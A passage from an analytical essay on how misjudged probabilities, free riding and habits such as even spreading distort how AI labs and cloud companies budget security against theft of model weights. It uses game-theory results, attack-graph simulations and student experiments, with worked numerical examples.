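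Biased players can settle in between. When nobody is making an effort, the chance of a successful attack is 100%, where the curve is steep, and so a little effort looks very worthwhile. As the chance falls towards the flat middle of the curve, further effort looks less and less useful, and at some point the players stop. Hota and Sundaram show that they stop where the slope of the curve equals the cost ratio:

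w′(X) = Nb/L

Here X is the true chance of a successful attack at this equilibrium, and the slope w′(X) is the number of percentage points the attack chance seems to fall for each point it really falls. X is always above 1/e, or about 37%. Solving the equation for a mild and a strong bias gives these chances:

| Cost ratio Nb/L | Unbiased (α = 1) | Mild bias (α = 0.8) | Strong bias (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
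| 0.9 | 0% | 69% | 86% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 96% |

Stronger bias lowers the chance of a successful attack when protection is expensive relative to the loss, but raises it when the ratio of protection cost to loss is more moderate. For these two values of α, the effect changes direction at a ratio of about 1.2. Bias does a lot of harm in the top row, where unbiased players would have protected themselves fully, and only a little good in the bottom row, where free riding would have left them with no protection.

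If players differ in how biased they are, some may contribute nothing and rely on the others. At a cost ratio of 2, a strongly biased player (α = 0.4) keeps contributing until the chance of an attack falls to 96%, while a mildly biased player (α = 0.8) would stop at 99% and so contributes nothing. At a ratio of 0.9 the roles reverse, and only the mildly biased player contributes. Hota and Sundaram prove that, with enough players, a mixed group like this has only one possible equilibrium attack chance.

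### How bias can hold full protection together

A group of identical biased players may have a second equilibrium in which they all make a full effort. Suppose ten custodians would each lose 1,000 in a theft, and full effort costs each of them 150. An unbiased custodian reduces its expected loss by only 100 by contributing, so none of the ten contributes. If all ten are biased and already contributing, the risk is zero. A custodian that dropped out would raise the risk to 10%, which it perceives as 17.9% at α = 0.65. Dropping out would save it 150 but seem to add an expected loss of 179, so all ten keep contributing. Each spends 150 for full protection instead of losing 1,000.

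Misjudged probability helps most in this case, which depends on having many custodians. With ten custodians, one dropout creates a small risk, which the curve inflates. With three, one dropout creates a 33% risk, which the curve barely changes, so biased custodians stay in at any price up to 345, compared with 333 for unbiased ones. With two, the effect reverses because a dropout creates a 50% risk that biased custodians see as 45%, and the highest price at which both stay in falls from 500 to 455. Most frontier models have three or four custodians.

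This result also depends on full effort reducing the risk to zero. If a 10% risk remains when all ten make their best effort, a single dropout raises it to 19%. The true increase is 9 points but looks like only 7, so bias now makes dropping out more tempting. Even SL5 only "plausibly" stops a top-priority state operation, so a realistic version of this game would leave some risk however hard everyone tried.

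Full protection isn't guaranteed even with many custodians. Bias makes it a possible equilibrium, which it wasn't before, but doesn't lead the custodians to choose it. The equilibrium with partial effort also exists, and in the example with ten custodians and a price of 150, it leaves a 93% chance of theft.

### The weakest link

Protecting separate copies of the weights more closely resembles the weakest-link game. If full effort costs less than the loss, unbiased players in that game can settle at any common level of effort, from none to full. If full effort costs more than the loss, they make no effort.

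With α = 0.65, bias changes none of this as long as full effort costs less than 65% of the loss. The slope of the curve never falls below α, so even where protection looks least useful, it still looks worth its price. Above that price bias removes some of the equilibria, but once full effort costs more than the loss, bias adds some instead:

| Price of full effort, as a share of the loss | Stable chances of theft, unbiased | Stable chances of theft, α = 0.65 |
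|---|---|---|
| 40% | Anything from 0% to 100% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| 70% | Anything from 0% to 100% | Up to 7.5%, or 57% and above |
| 90% | Anything from 0% to 100% | 78% and above |
| 120% | 100% only | 89% and above |

At 90%, bias rules out good protection. At 120%, which might describe a cloud company with little of its own at stake, bias allows a small effort where an unbiased company would make none. The top row is probably closest to a developer's position, since most security measures cost a developer far less than losing the model would. In that row, the custodians can get stuck at a low level of protection, but misjudged probability doesn't cause it.

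In the best-shot game, at most one player pays, just as without bias, and that player chooses whatever a sole owner with the same bias would choose. At α = 0.65, the player makes full effort only if the price is below about 85% of the loss.

### The two-custodian game with distorted odds

Kunreuther and Heal's game is a cleaner test of whether misjudging probability raises or lowers spending, because each custodian either pays 185 for protection against a loss of 1,000 or pays nothing. At α = 0.65, a custodian perceives its direct risk of 0.2 as about 0.26 and the 0.1 risk from an unprotected partner as about 0.18.

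If the partner protects, protection now seems to save 256. If the partner doesn't, it seems to save 0.256 × (1 − 0.179) × 1,000, or about 210. Both figures exceed 185, so each custodian protects whatever the other does. The bias therefore solves the coordination problem by eliminating the equilibrium in which neither protects. Even a small bias is enough, since the lower figure is still about 190 at α = 0.9.

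That result assumes that a custodian distorts its own risk and its partner's risk separately and then combines them. If it combines them correctly first and its partner is unprotected, it compares a total risk of 28% without protection to 10% with it. It perceives these as 31% and 18%, so protection seems to save only 131. The bad equilibrium then survives over a much wider range of prices, from 131 to 256 instead of 180 to 200. Whether bias helps or hurts total spending therefore depends on the order in which custodians combine and distort risks, which also determines where the money goes in the attack-graph models.

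| How the custodian treats the odds | Value of protection if the partner protects | Value if the partner doesn't | Outcome at a price of 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 200 | 180 | Both protect or neither does |
| Distorts each risk (α = 0.65) | 256 | 210 | Both protect |
| Distorts only the total (α = 0.65) | 256 | 131 | Both protect or neither does |
| Ignores the partner's risk | 200 | 200 | Both protect |
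| Ignores both risks | 0 | 0 | Neither protects |

Treating the whole risk as zero has the opposite effect from inflating it (bottom row). Neither custodian buys protection at any price, whatever its partner promises.

Ignoring only the partner's risk can lead a custodian to spend more on protection. A custodian with a threshold of concern between 0.1 and 0.2 overlooks the danger from its partner, which was its only reason not to protect itself. This depends on the partner's risk being the smaller of the two. With full copies of the weights, the two risks are equal, so a custodian that overlooks one because it is small will overlook both.

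### Which mistake fits the theft of weights?

Custodians have had little chance to learn from experience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, though the report evidently doesn't count the Meta and Mistral leaks. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A custodian with a 3% yearly risk has an 86% chance of getting through five years without a theft, and might not notice one if the thief carefully left the original files in place. Custodians are therefore in a similar position to the students who never met the rare event, which suggests that they spend too little.

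But people who set security budgets also read estimates of the odds, and described odds tend to have the opposite effect. These estimates differ widely, though. In May 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance that a leading AI company would announce a theft of its weights by the end of the year at 41%, while an automated trader estimated 18% and bet against them. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm by the end of the year that OpenAI weights had been taken in a single July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both questions concern announcements or confirmations, so the chance of an actual theft could be higher.

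At α = 0.65, a security chief would treat an 18% chance as 24% and a 41% chance as 40%. The two estimates differ by 23 points, and the distortion moves neither by more than about 6. The chief's choice of which estimate to believe could easily affect the budget more than any bias in weighing it.

The risk may not be small either. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, counts a lab as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt lasting under two months. If a lab faced six such attempts in a year, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 26%. The labs may fall short of that standard against states. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at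 OpenAI and Anthropic, as calling even SL3 "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China. If a capable state would probably succeed, and stopping it is expensive, the developer is in the part of the curve where bias lowers spending.

Much then depends on which probability the budget holder sees. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries, and that an upgrade would lower the 90% to 60%. The yearly risk of theft falls from 4.5% to 3%. To a manager with α = 0.65 who thinks in yearly risks, this 1.5-point fall looks like 2 points, so the upgrade looks better than it is. To a manager with the same α who has just read the results of a simulated attack, the 30-point fall in the chance of success looks like 27 points, so the upgrade looks slightly worse than it is.

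Markets may not correct these mistakes. Sunstein expects competition to reduce probability neglect for ordinary products, because some buyers distinguish a small risk from a tiny one, and their choices affect prices. Few customers can see how well a lab guards its weights, so a lab that misjudges the risk would lose little business to a lab that judges it correctly.

For a risk that is small and reasonably cheap to reduce, probability weighting predicts that a custodian will spend too much in total, or at least no less than an unbiased one. It predicts too little spending only under narrower conditions, such as when a thief is likely to succeed and costly to stop. If misjudged probability does lower total spending, inexperience and a threshold of concern are better explanations. Sunstein notes that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then decline as memories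 fade. If inexperience keeps budgets low, the first confirmed theft from a large lab should raise spending at its rivals too, including those whose own risk hasn't changed. If a threshold is responsible, telling a board that it faces a 14% risk over five years should raise spending more than telling it that the risk is about 3% a year.

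## Do the effects of budget and interdependence appear when labs and clouds share the defence?

The behavioural account predicts that the damage from misjudged probability depends on the defender's budget and on the network. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction on companies that hold model weights. The evidence comes from the Purdue group's simulations of power and control systems, which hold the budget fixed and so cover only how it is misallocated.

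### Budget size in the power-grid case

The group's main test case is DER.1, which a US working group on electricity-sector cybersecurity ranked as the riskiest failure scenario for small, scattered power sources. In this scenario, an attacker gets into the control panel of a solar generator or an electric-vehicle charger and changes its settings so that it keeps supplying power during a fault. That could damage equipment or electrocute a repair crew.

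In their attack-graph paper, Abdallah and colleagues compare two operators' total expected loss at equilibrium with the loss under an unbiased planner. Each operator has half of the budget, and loses 200 if its own device fails and 100 if either device fails. As α approaches 1 and bias disappears, the two losses become equal, so self-interest does no harm here and the whole gap comes from bias. The gap widens as α falls. It also widens as the budget grows, because the planner puts the extra money on the choke point while biased operators spend part of it elsewhere. Abdallah and colleagues add that the budget effect "does not hold for all networks". They give no example, but one is a single route with no branches, where bias does no harm at any budget.

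Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *BASCPS*, put numbers on the same scenario.

| Total budget | Extra loss if both operators have α = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1.1% |
| $5 | 12.4% |
| $10 | 28.2% |

With a budget of $20, the loss was close to zero with or without bias, so *BASCPS* describes the harm from bias as worst at moderate budgets. In its simulation of an industrial control system, bias raised the loss by up to 60% at moderate budgets and made a negligible difference at budgets of $30 or more.

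Two papers from the same group report different effects of budget because they measure harm differently. The attack-graph paper divides one loss by another, which can give a large ratio even when both losses are tiny, and there the harm grows with the budget. *BASCPS* also considers how large the losses are, and there the harm peaks at intermediate budgets.

### More links, more equipment and more defenders

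The simulated industrial control system has two operators, whose control networks share a corporate network and an equipment supplier. In the Morshed simulations, Abdallah and colleagues added direct links between the two control networks. Going from the fewest links to the most raised total loss by 462%, even though neither operator was biased. Much of the damage from interdependence can therefore occur without misjudgment, because more links give an attacker more ways in.

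Bias can amplify the losses from added links. In DER.1, increasing the number of links from 2 to 12 raised the loss by 500% for unbiased operators and by 1,230% for operators with α = 0.6, so the ratio of biased to unbiased loss more than doubled. Abdallah and colleagues explain that biased operators spend a growing share of their money on the new criss-crossing steps and less on the critical ones.

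Larger systems showed a similar pattern. When each operator of the industrial control system had to protect 18 field controllers instead of 3, with no extra money, the loss rose by 344% without bias and by 882% at α = 0.4. In DER.1, a bias of α = 0.6 added 8.7% to the loss with 4 operators and 26.2% with 16, although each new operator brought its own $10. Each new operator adds risk for the rest because any of them can lose the asset they all share. Most frontier models have three or four custodians, so the figure for 4 operators is the closer comparison.

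### Splitting and pooling the money

Joint defence lets each operator spend money in the other's system as well as its own. In the industrial control system, at a moderate budget, joint defence cut total loss by 25% when both operators were strongly biased (α = 0.4) and by 10% when they were mildly biased (α = 0.8).

The benefit of joint defence was much larger in DER.1 when one operator held only 20% of the money. Joint defence then cut the loss by 88.5% for unbiased operators and 81.2% for operators with α = 0.6, so pooling doesn't always help biased defenders more. When the budget split was 40:60 or more unequal, two biased operators who could spend anywhere did better than two unbiased ones who could spend only on their own parts of the system. Labs and cloud companies have very different budgets and stakes, so letting them spend on each other's defences may do more good than correcting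 how they judge the odds.

A central planner who controlled both budgets did not change the result when the operators had equal budgets. With unequal budgets totalling $10, the gap between the planner's result and the operators' own was 5.7% without bias and 14% with bias (α = 0.6).

Unequal budgets also made bias more harmful. Strong bias raised the loss by 25% when one operator held 20% of the money, compared with 6% when the budgets were equal. Both operators waste some of their money, and the poorer one has little to begin with. In the Morshed paper, Abdallah and colleagues report these two figures for the industrial control system, but *BASCPS* gives the same pair for DER.1. For DER.1, they are hard to reconcile with the 28% that a milder bias added to the loss at the same total budget, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

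### Random mistakes can produce the same budget effect

Newer work by members of the group uses quantal response, in which the defender knows the true odds but makes random mistakes. The chance of choosing a plan is proportional to

exp(−λC)

where C is the plan's expected cost and λ measures how reliably the defender picks cheaper plans. At λ = 0 the defender chooses at random, and at a very high λ it almost always chooses the best plan.

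*A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* applies quantal response to one defender with two separate sites, and its bound on inefficiency rises with the budget. In *A Quantal Response Analysis of Human Decision-Making in Interdependent Security Games*, Azim, Cason and Abdallah (2024) apply it to several defenders on an attack graph and find that inefficiency grows exponentially with the budget.

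A small example shows why. Suppose the defender of the six-step network from earlier considers only two plans, putting the whole budget on a choke point or spreading it evenly over all six steps. The loss from a theft is 1, and λ is 50.

| Budget (units) | Chance of choosing the even spread | Average risk of theft, compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 1.02 times |
| 6 | 31% | 3.0 times |
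| 12 | 50% | 28 times |

With a budget of 12 units, both plans leave so little risk that the defender barely notices the difference and chooses between them almost at random. A ratio that rises with the budget is therefore poor evidence that anyone distorts probabilities.

Where defenders put their money is more informative. Random error leads them to spend some of it on steps that no sensible attacker would use, as does a habit of giving every component something, but probability weighting alone never does. *BASCPS* also simulates defenders who judge the odds correctly but put a minimum amount on every step. Depending on the size of the minimum, their loss was up to 8.3 times the best achievable in DER.1 and up to 826 times in the industrial control system. With probability weighting alone, the corresponding figures were at most 3.3 and 3.6 times. If a lab spreads its money thinly over everything,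 that may add more to its losses than misjudged probability does.

### A model-weights example with a growing budget

The network below is an illustration and doesn't describe any company's systems. A thief has to break into a release system, which sends out encrypted copies of the weights, then get through two steps inside one of n clouds, and finally break the key system:

- thief → release system → cloud 1, 2, … or n (two steps) → key system → readable weights

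One security chief controls the whole budget of B units. As before, x units on a step cut the thief's chance of getting past it to exp(−x). An unbiased chief puts all the money on the shared steps, so every route carries B units. A chief with α = 0.5 gives each step inside a cloud 1/n² as much as each shared step, by the same reasoning as in the six-step example. Each route then carries

B(n² + 1) / (n(n + 1))

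With two clouds this comes to 5B/6. The last column below assumes that a theft costs the developer $3 billion, as in the earlier examples.

| Budget (units) | Risk, unbiased | Risk, α = 0.5 | Ratio | Excess risk | Extra expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0% | 8.2% | 1.65 | 0.032 | $97 million |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 2.72 | 0.004 | $13 million |
| 12 | 0.0006% | 0.0045% | 7.39 | 0.00004 | $0.1 million |

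As the budget grows, the ratio of the risk with bias to the risk without it rises, but the difference between the two risks shrinks. The biased chief divides the money in the same proportions at every budget and always wastes a sixth of it. A sixth of a bigger budget is more units, and each wasted unit multiplies the risk by about 2.7, so the ratio rises. The difference shrinks because both risks approach zero.

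The difference is also small when the budget is very small, because there is little money to misallocate. It rises from zero to a peak of 6.7 percentage points at a budget of about 1.1 units, then falls. *BASCPS* describes this pattern as bias doing most harm at moderate budgets.

The last column matters most to a developer deciding whether to correct the bias. At 12 units, correcting the allocation would save only about $118,000 in expected losses per attack, although the ratio looks alarming. Saving money on defence may be the better reason to correct the bias. An unbiased chief could reach the same risk with 10 units, and the two spare units might be worth far more than $118,000.

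### Adding more clouds

The next comparison keeps the budget at six units and varies the number of clouds. The last column describes a different arrangement, in which each company holds a complete, usable copy and the thief doesn't have to get past any shared step.

| Clouds or copies | Shared steps, unbiased | Shared steps, α = 0.5 | Ratio | Separate identical copies, with or without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
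| 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 2.72 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.61% | 2.46 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.40% | 1.63 | 55% |

With shared steps, the harm from bias falls once there are more than three clouds. To make theft from the clouds harder, the chief has to spend on all of them, because the thief will use whichever one the chief leaves out. With ten clouds, each unit of spending gives each cloud only a tenth of a unit of protection, which looks like poor value even to a biased chief. The clouds' share of the budget falls from a third with two clouds to an eleventh with ten. With a mild bias (α = 0.8), the effect almost disappears, and the ratio is only 1.02 at four clouds.

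This differs from the simulations, where more links made bias more harmful. The links in DER.1 joined two operators' systems and raised the risk even for unbiased operators. In the weights example, every new route still crosses both shared steps, so adding a cloud doesn't help the thief if the chief spends well. "More interdependence" can mean either kind of change, and the behavioural account doesn't predict the same result for both.

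The number of steps inside each cloud matters more than the number of clouds. With two clouds, the ratio rises from 2.72 to 4.48 when each has four steps instead of two, and to 7.39 when each has eight. With eight steps, the biased chief spends two thirds of the budget inside the clouds and wastes half of that. The extra layers at RAND's higher security levels could therefore make bias more harmful.

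How easy each step is to defend also matters. If a unit spent inside a cloud does twice as much good as a unit spent on a shared step, the two uses of money are equally good in the two-cloud network, and bias does not reduce protection. If it does four times as much good, an unbiased chief spends everything inside the clouds, while a chief with α = 0.5 leaves a third of the money on the shared steps and gets a sixth less protection. Bias then leaves too much money at the choke point, whereas in the earlier case it spread money too widely. This could happen if a company had already hardened its key system so much that further improvements were very expensive.

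Bias does not raise the risk when the copies are separate and identical, because a biased chief sees them as equally dangerous and divides the money equally among them, as an unbiased chief would. But for both chiefs the risk rises steeply with the number of copies, since no spending protects more than one copy. Keeping the risk at 0.25% would take 12 units with two copies and 24 with four. With the budget unchanged, moving from one copy to two raises the risk twentyfold, while bias in the shared network never raises it by more than a factor of 2.72.

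Most frontier models seem to be held as separate copies, so the last column is probably closer to real custody than the others. But real copies aren't identical. If one copy is behind five steps and the other behind two, a chief with α = 0.5 gives the five-step copy only 1.7 of the six units, and the risk is 18% instead of 5%. The behavioural account predicts harm from bias in this arrangement only if the copies differ in this way.

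### When each custodian controls its own budget

OpenAI can't direct Amazon's security budget, so a single chief with all six units is unrealistic. Suppose instead that the developer owns both shared steps and has three units, two clouds have 1.5 units each, and each company can spend only on its own systems. Every route then has 4.5 units of defence, and the thief's chance of success is 1.1%, higher than the 0.67% when a strongly biased chief controls everything.

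Bias makes no difference here because no company has to choose between spending on a choke point and spending on a branch. Every route crosses both of the developer's steps, and each cloud's two steps come one after the other, so how a company divides money between its own two steps doesn't matter. All the misallocation comes from the boundaries between the companies.

The risk depends on how the budget is divided. It is 0.45% if the developer has 4.8 of the six units and 2.7% if the developer has only 1.2.

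Allowing the clouds to help pay for the key system could bring the risk down to 0.25%, but they might not contribute even if their contracts permitted it. Suppose cloud 1 moves its 1.5 units to the key system while cloud 2 keeps spending on its own systems. The thief then goes through cloud 1, where the route still has 4.5 units of defence in total, so cloud 1 gains nothing by moving first. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for each company to guard only its own systems, even if nobody is biased. Bias makes this equilibrium harder to leave, because a biased cloud company thinks that moving money from its own lightly defended steps to the better-defended key system would make theft more likely. This analysis also takes the budgets as given, although free riding would shrink them.

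Separate budgets can lead to too much protection as well as too little. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, 2015) studies rational defenders who each guard several targets. When the targets are independent, defenders have an incentive to overprotect them, presumably because each wants the attacker to go after someone else's. When a failure can spread from one target to another, defenders may spend too much or too little, depending on how the targets are connected and how easily failures spread.

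Rival labs with different models are closer to the independent case than companies holding the same weights, because a lab gains if a thief picks its competitor. Lou's result covers how much defenders spend as well as where they spend it, and it also doesn't depend on their misjudging probability.

### Where the attack-graph model fits weight theft poorly

The advice to concentrate on a choke point relies on assumptions that may fail for weights, and they don't all fail in the same direction. The model treats each step as independent, so beating one defence makes the next no easier. In a real company, one administrator's password may open several systems, and several layers may run the same faulty software. The model also gives the thief only one attempt, because the defender detects the thief after any failed step and removes them from the network. A patient state operation may keep the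 access it has gained and retry the failed step.

The table uses the earlier example with two clouds and six units. The third column adds a 1% chance that the thief can exploit a flaw that defeats the key system, whatever the company has spent on it. The last column removes the flaw and gives the thief ten independent tries at each step.

| How the chief divides six units | Basic model | 1% chance of a flaw in the key system | Ten tries at each step |
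|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on the key system | 0.25% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 3 on each shared step | 0.25% | 0.30% | 16% |
| As a chief with α = 0.5 would | 0.67% | 0.72% | 59% |

If one flaw could defeat the key system, the biased plan is safer than spending everything on that system, even though spending everything there is perfect in the basic model. The best of the three plans divides the money between the two shared steps. If the thief can keep trying, one very strong step is far better than several moderate ones, and the harm from bias rises from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 24. An outsider who sees a lab spreading its money can't call that a mistake without knowing which of these dangers the lab had in mind.

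*BASCPS* handles dependent steps by splitting a step into several versions according to how the attacker reached it, each with its own probability. In the weights example, the key system might have one version for each cloud. The graph grows quickly if a step depends on choices the attacker made much earlier, and someone has to estimate a probability for every version.

To set those probabilities, *BASCPS* could use published severity scores for known software flaws, which gave starting values of 71% for physical access and 61% for network access in DER.1. No such scores exist for a state's secret methods. The group checked whether its results depended on the exact figures. In 1,000 runs of the Morshed simulations with random starting probabilities, biased defenders lost on average 1.53 times as much as unbiased ones. In *BASCPS*, random errors in the estimates also affected unbiased defenders'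 results less than biased defenders' results.

However, a lab's estimates could all be wrong in the same direction, rather than scattered randomly around the right answer. If each unit of spending in the two-cloud example bought half as much protection as the chief believed, the unbiased plan would leave a 5% risk instead of 0.25%. That error adds about 11 times as much risk as the bias does.

Insiders start partway along the route, which the model can represent by adding another entry point. An employee who can already release copies of the weights starts beyond the release system, so if the chief has put all six units there, the employee faces no defence. With all six on the key system, the chance of theft is still 0.25%, and under the biased plan it is 5%. In the basic model the two systems were equally good places to spend, but this kind of insider makes the key system the better choice.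 An employee who runs the key system is harder to represent. Stopping that person might take a rule that two people must approve every release of a key, and the graph would need a further step for that rule, with its own unknown probability.

The model also assumes that the thief knows which route is weakest. That is a cautious assumption for planning, but an outside thief may not know how well each company guards its copy. If the risks at three custodians are 2%, 2% and 10%, a thief who chose one at random would succeed 4.7% of the time instead of 10%. Halving the developer's 2% would then lower the overall risk to 4.3%, whereas it would achieve nothing against a well-informed thief. Halving cloud B's 10% would lower the risk further, to 3%.

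## Do the people who set security budgets misjudge probabilities in this way?

The simulations assume that defenders are biased. The Purdue group ran laboratory experiments with students to see how people actually divide a security budget. Most of the students wasted some protection, but distorted probabilities explain only part of the waste. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on the executives who approve budgets at labs and cloud companies.

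### The Morshed experiment

For the Morshed paper, Abdallah and colleagues had 145 students defend a valuable asset on two small attack graphs. Each student played ten rounds on each graph. In each round, they placed 24 units of defence on the graph's steps, then learned whether the attack had succeeded. Students earned $5 for taking part, plus $7.50 for each graph if their defence held in one randomly chosen round on it.

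The first network had two routes that shared only their last step. An unbiased defender puts all 24 units on that step, and 27% of the students did so. Many of the others put somewhat fewer there, as probability weighting predicts. But some put fewer than ten there, which probability weighting can explain only if α is below about 0.4. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that students who put between five and ten units on the shared step may have strongly preferred to spread their units around. Even that preference can't explain anyone who put fewer than four there, since an equal split over the five steps gives each almost five.

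The second network had a cross-over step, which let an attacker switch from one route to the other halfway. Defending this step is useless because the attacker can stay on either of the direct routes. This is true for every value of α, so a student who misjudges probabilities but makes no other mistake should leave the step undefended. Only 29% of students did, and the other 71% made an error that probability weighting doesn't predict.

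Practice helped a little, with students moving an average of about one more unit to the shared step over the ten rounds. In *BASCPS*, Abdallah and colleagues report that 32% of the same 145 students improved, 41% didn't change and 27% got worse.

### Did the two papers use the same students?

Woods and colleagues report a longer experiment with 91 students. They used the same Purdue laboratory, 24 units and ten rounds per network as the Morshed paper, and four of their five networks have one of the two shapes in that paper. The two samples probably overlap, though neither paper seems to state whether they do. An earlier poster by Abdallah and colleagues reports that 24% of students were unbiased and 18.5% put nothing on the cross-over step. Those percentages fit 13 and 10 people out of 54, and adding those 54 to the 91 in Woods and colleagues' experiment gives 145, the number of participants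 in the Morshed paper.

A successful defence earned $7.50 in the Morshed paper but about $4.30 in Woods and colleagues' experiment, which is one reason to doubt that the two papers share participants. Still, it seems safest to treat them as one body of evidence from about 145 students rather than as independent studies with 236 in total.

### Five networks

The students in Woods and colleagues' study defended five networks in random order. A computerised attacker saw where they had put their units and took the weakest route. The Red, Orange and Yellow networks all have two routes that share a last step, but the units give a different amount of protection in each network. In Red, putting all 24 units on one step stops 73% of attacks there, compared with 54% in Orange. Yellow uses the formula described earlier, under which even an unbiased defender spreads some units around. Blue has the useless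 cross-over step, and Green has one route of five steps and one of two.

| Network | Choice measured | Unbiased prediction | Prediction at α = 0.5 | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Units on the shared step | 24 | 17.4 | 26% put all 24 there |
| Orange | Units on the shared step | 24 | 14.9 | 16% put all 24 there |
| Yellow | Units on the shared step | 15.6 | 12.7 | 14% put all 24 there |
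| Blue | Units on the cross-over step | 0 | 0 | About a third put none there; 46% averaged more than one |
| Green | Units on the five-step route | 12 | 4.8 | 20% put 12 there, 25% put fewer and over half put more |

(The results leave out four students whose decision times the software failed to record.)

In each of the three networks with a shared step, about 40% of students put less defence on that step than even a very low α could explain. In Green, the behavioural account predicts too little defence on the long route, but the most common mistake was to put too much there. Students who gave every step the same amount would make that mistake, because the long route has more steps.

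### Two measures of α that disagree

Woods and colleagues also measured each student's α in two separate tasks, because someone can put too few units on a shared step without misjudging probabilities. One was a standard series of choices between gambles. In the other, the students played the attacker and chose between two routes with stated odds.

For example, one route had two steps, with 42% and 41% chances of success. The other had a step with a 6% chance followed by a certain one. The first route is much better for the attacker, with an overall chance of 17% against 6%. But if a student with α = 0.5 distorts each step's probability before multiplying, the first route looks like 15% and the second like 19%, so the student picks the second. Students with an α above about 0.6 would pick the first. By choosing each new question based on the earlier answers, the software could narrow down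 a student's α.

Most students had only a mild bias. A fifth of them had an α of at least 0.95, another fifth were between 0.90 and 0.95, and another between 0.80 and 0.90. The most biased fifth were below 0.64. The typical student was therefore much less biased than the defenders in many of the examples above, who had α = 0.5.

The two measures of α were also only weakly correlated, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. If α were a stable trait that affected all of a person's decisions, both tasks should have detected it. Woods and colleagues suggest that differences in procedure, or in the students' cognitive ability, may explain the mismatch. They rely mainly on the attacker task because it more closely resembles the defence task. But this similarity is also a weakness, because a student who finds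 network diagrams confusing may do badly at both.

### Links with choices that α should not affect

Woods and colleagues then checked whether students with a higher α (less bias) made the choices that the behavioural account predicts.

| Choice | Predicted correlation with α | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Red: units on the shared step | Positive | 0.26 |
| Orange: units on the shared step | Positive | 0.23 |
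| Yellow: units on the shared step | Positive | 0.07 |
| Blue: units on the cross-over step | None | −0.29 |
| Green: units on the long route minus units on the short one | Positive | −0.26 |

The results for Red and Orange support the account, though the relationships are weak. The Yellow result is indistinguishable from zero, which isn't surprising, because α makes less difference to the best choice in that network. Blue is the most serious problem for the account, because it has the strongest correlation of the five networks where the account predicts none. In Green, the correlation has the opposite sign from the one predicted.

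These results could all arise because some students understood the task better than others. Those students would have chosen the better route more often as attackers, giving them a higher α, and made fewer mistakes of every kind as defenders. Woods and colleagues accept that their measure of α probably reflects some cognitive ability. The measure correlated at 0.76 with how consistently the students answered the attacker questions.

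Another of their tests has the same weakness. Students with an α of at least 0.9 put less on the shared step in Yellow than in Red or Orange, as an unbiased defender should, while the more biased students did not clearly change their allocation. But students who had read the instructions carefully would also have been more likely to notice that the value of a unit had changed.

Woods and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate the effect of α while holding constant students' other habits, their subject, their grades and the time they took. A fall in α from 1 to 0.5 was associated with roughly 8 fewer units on the shared step in Red, 9.5 fewer in Orange and 14 fewer in Yellow. The model predicts falls of 6.6, 9.1 and 3.0.

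The estimates for Red and Orange are about the right size, but Red's could be chance and Orange's passes only a lenient significance test. The Yellow result is very unlikely to be chance, but it is several times too large, so α is probably still a proxy for something else. In Blue, the link with α is no longer clear, as the account predicts. In Green, the link still has the wrong sign, and Woods and colleagues have no explanation for it. Overall, the experiment somewhat supports the idea that probability weighting draws money away from choke points, but it is evidence against the idea that probability weighting draws money away from longer routes.

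### Spreading evenly, and stopping attacks early or late

Woods and colleagues used a program that sorted the students into ten groups based on their choices across all five networks. Two of the groups, with about 17% of the students, behaved much as unbiased defenders would. The patterns in the other eight groups suggested three habits besides probability weighting.

One was a tendency to give every option an equal share, which economists call naive diversification and have documented among people choosing retirement investments. Splitting money between several funds reduces an investor's risk of losing everything, but splitting units equally between the steps of an attack graph has no such benefit, because the steps all protect the same asset. Each extra unit that a student put on the useless step in Blue was associated with 3.4 fewer units on the shared step in Red, 2.8 fewer in Orange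 and 1.7 fewer in Yellow. The statistical evidence for these links was stronger than for the links with α in Red and Orange, but weaker in Yellow.

Other students put more units near the entry point to stop the attacker early. Woods and colleagues think these students may have wanted to avoid the dread of watching an attacker get closer. Still others put more units near the asset, perhaps to delay bad news. Neither preference makes much sense in this experiment, since the students learned the final result all at once and never watched the attacker move.

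A preference for stopping attacks early weakened protection here because the shared step came last. If that step had come first, the same preference would have improved protection. In the earlier example, the release system was at the start of the route and the key system was at the end. A security chief who prefers to stop thieves early would spend heavily on the release system, which does nothing against an insider who starts beyond it.

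These habits are hard to tell apart from probability weighting. Suppose a student in Red puts 16 units on the shared step and 2 on each of the others. Woods and colleagues point out that a student with an α of about 0.66 would do this, but so might one with a milder bias and some preference for spreading units out. An unbiased student with a mild preference for spreading and a stronger one for stopping attacks late might do it too.

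### What biases of this size would cost

According to both papers, even small biases matter when the losses are large. The six-step network from earlier gives a rough idea of how much they matter when there are six units to spend and a theft costs the developer $3 billion.

| How the chief divides six units | Chance of theft | Extra expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.25% | None |
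| α = 0.85, near the middle of the students | 0.26% | $0.4 million |
| α = 0.64, the edge of the most biased fifth | 0.49% | $7 million |
| One unit on every step | 1.8% | $48 million |

A typical student's probability weighting would hardly matter in this network. Spreading the money equally would be a mistake over 100 times as expensive. Most students spread their units less evenly than that, but this extreme case suggests that training aimed only at probability weighting could miss the more expensive mistake.

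### Experiments on how much to spend

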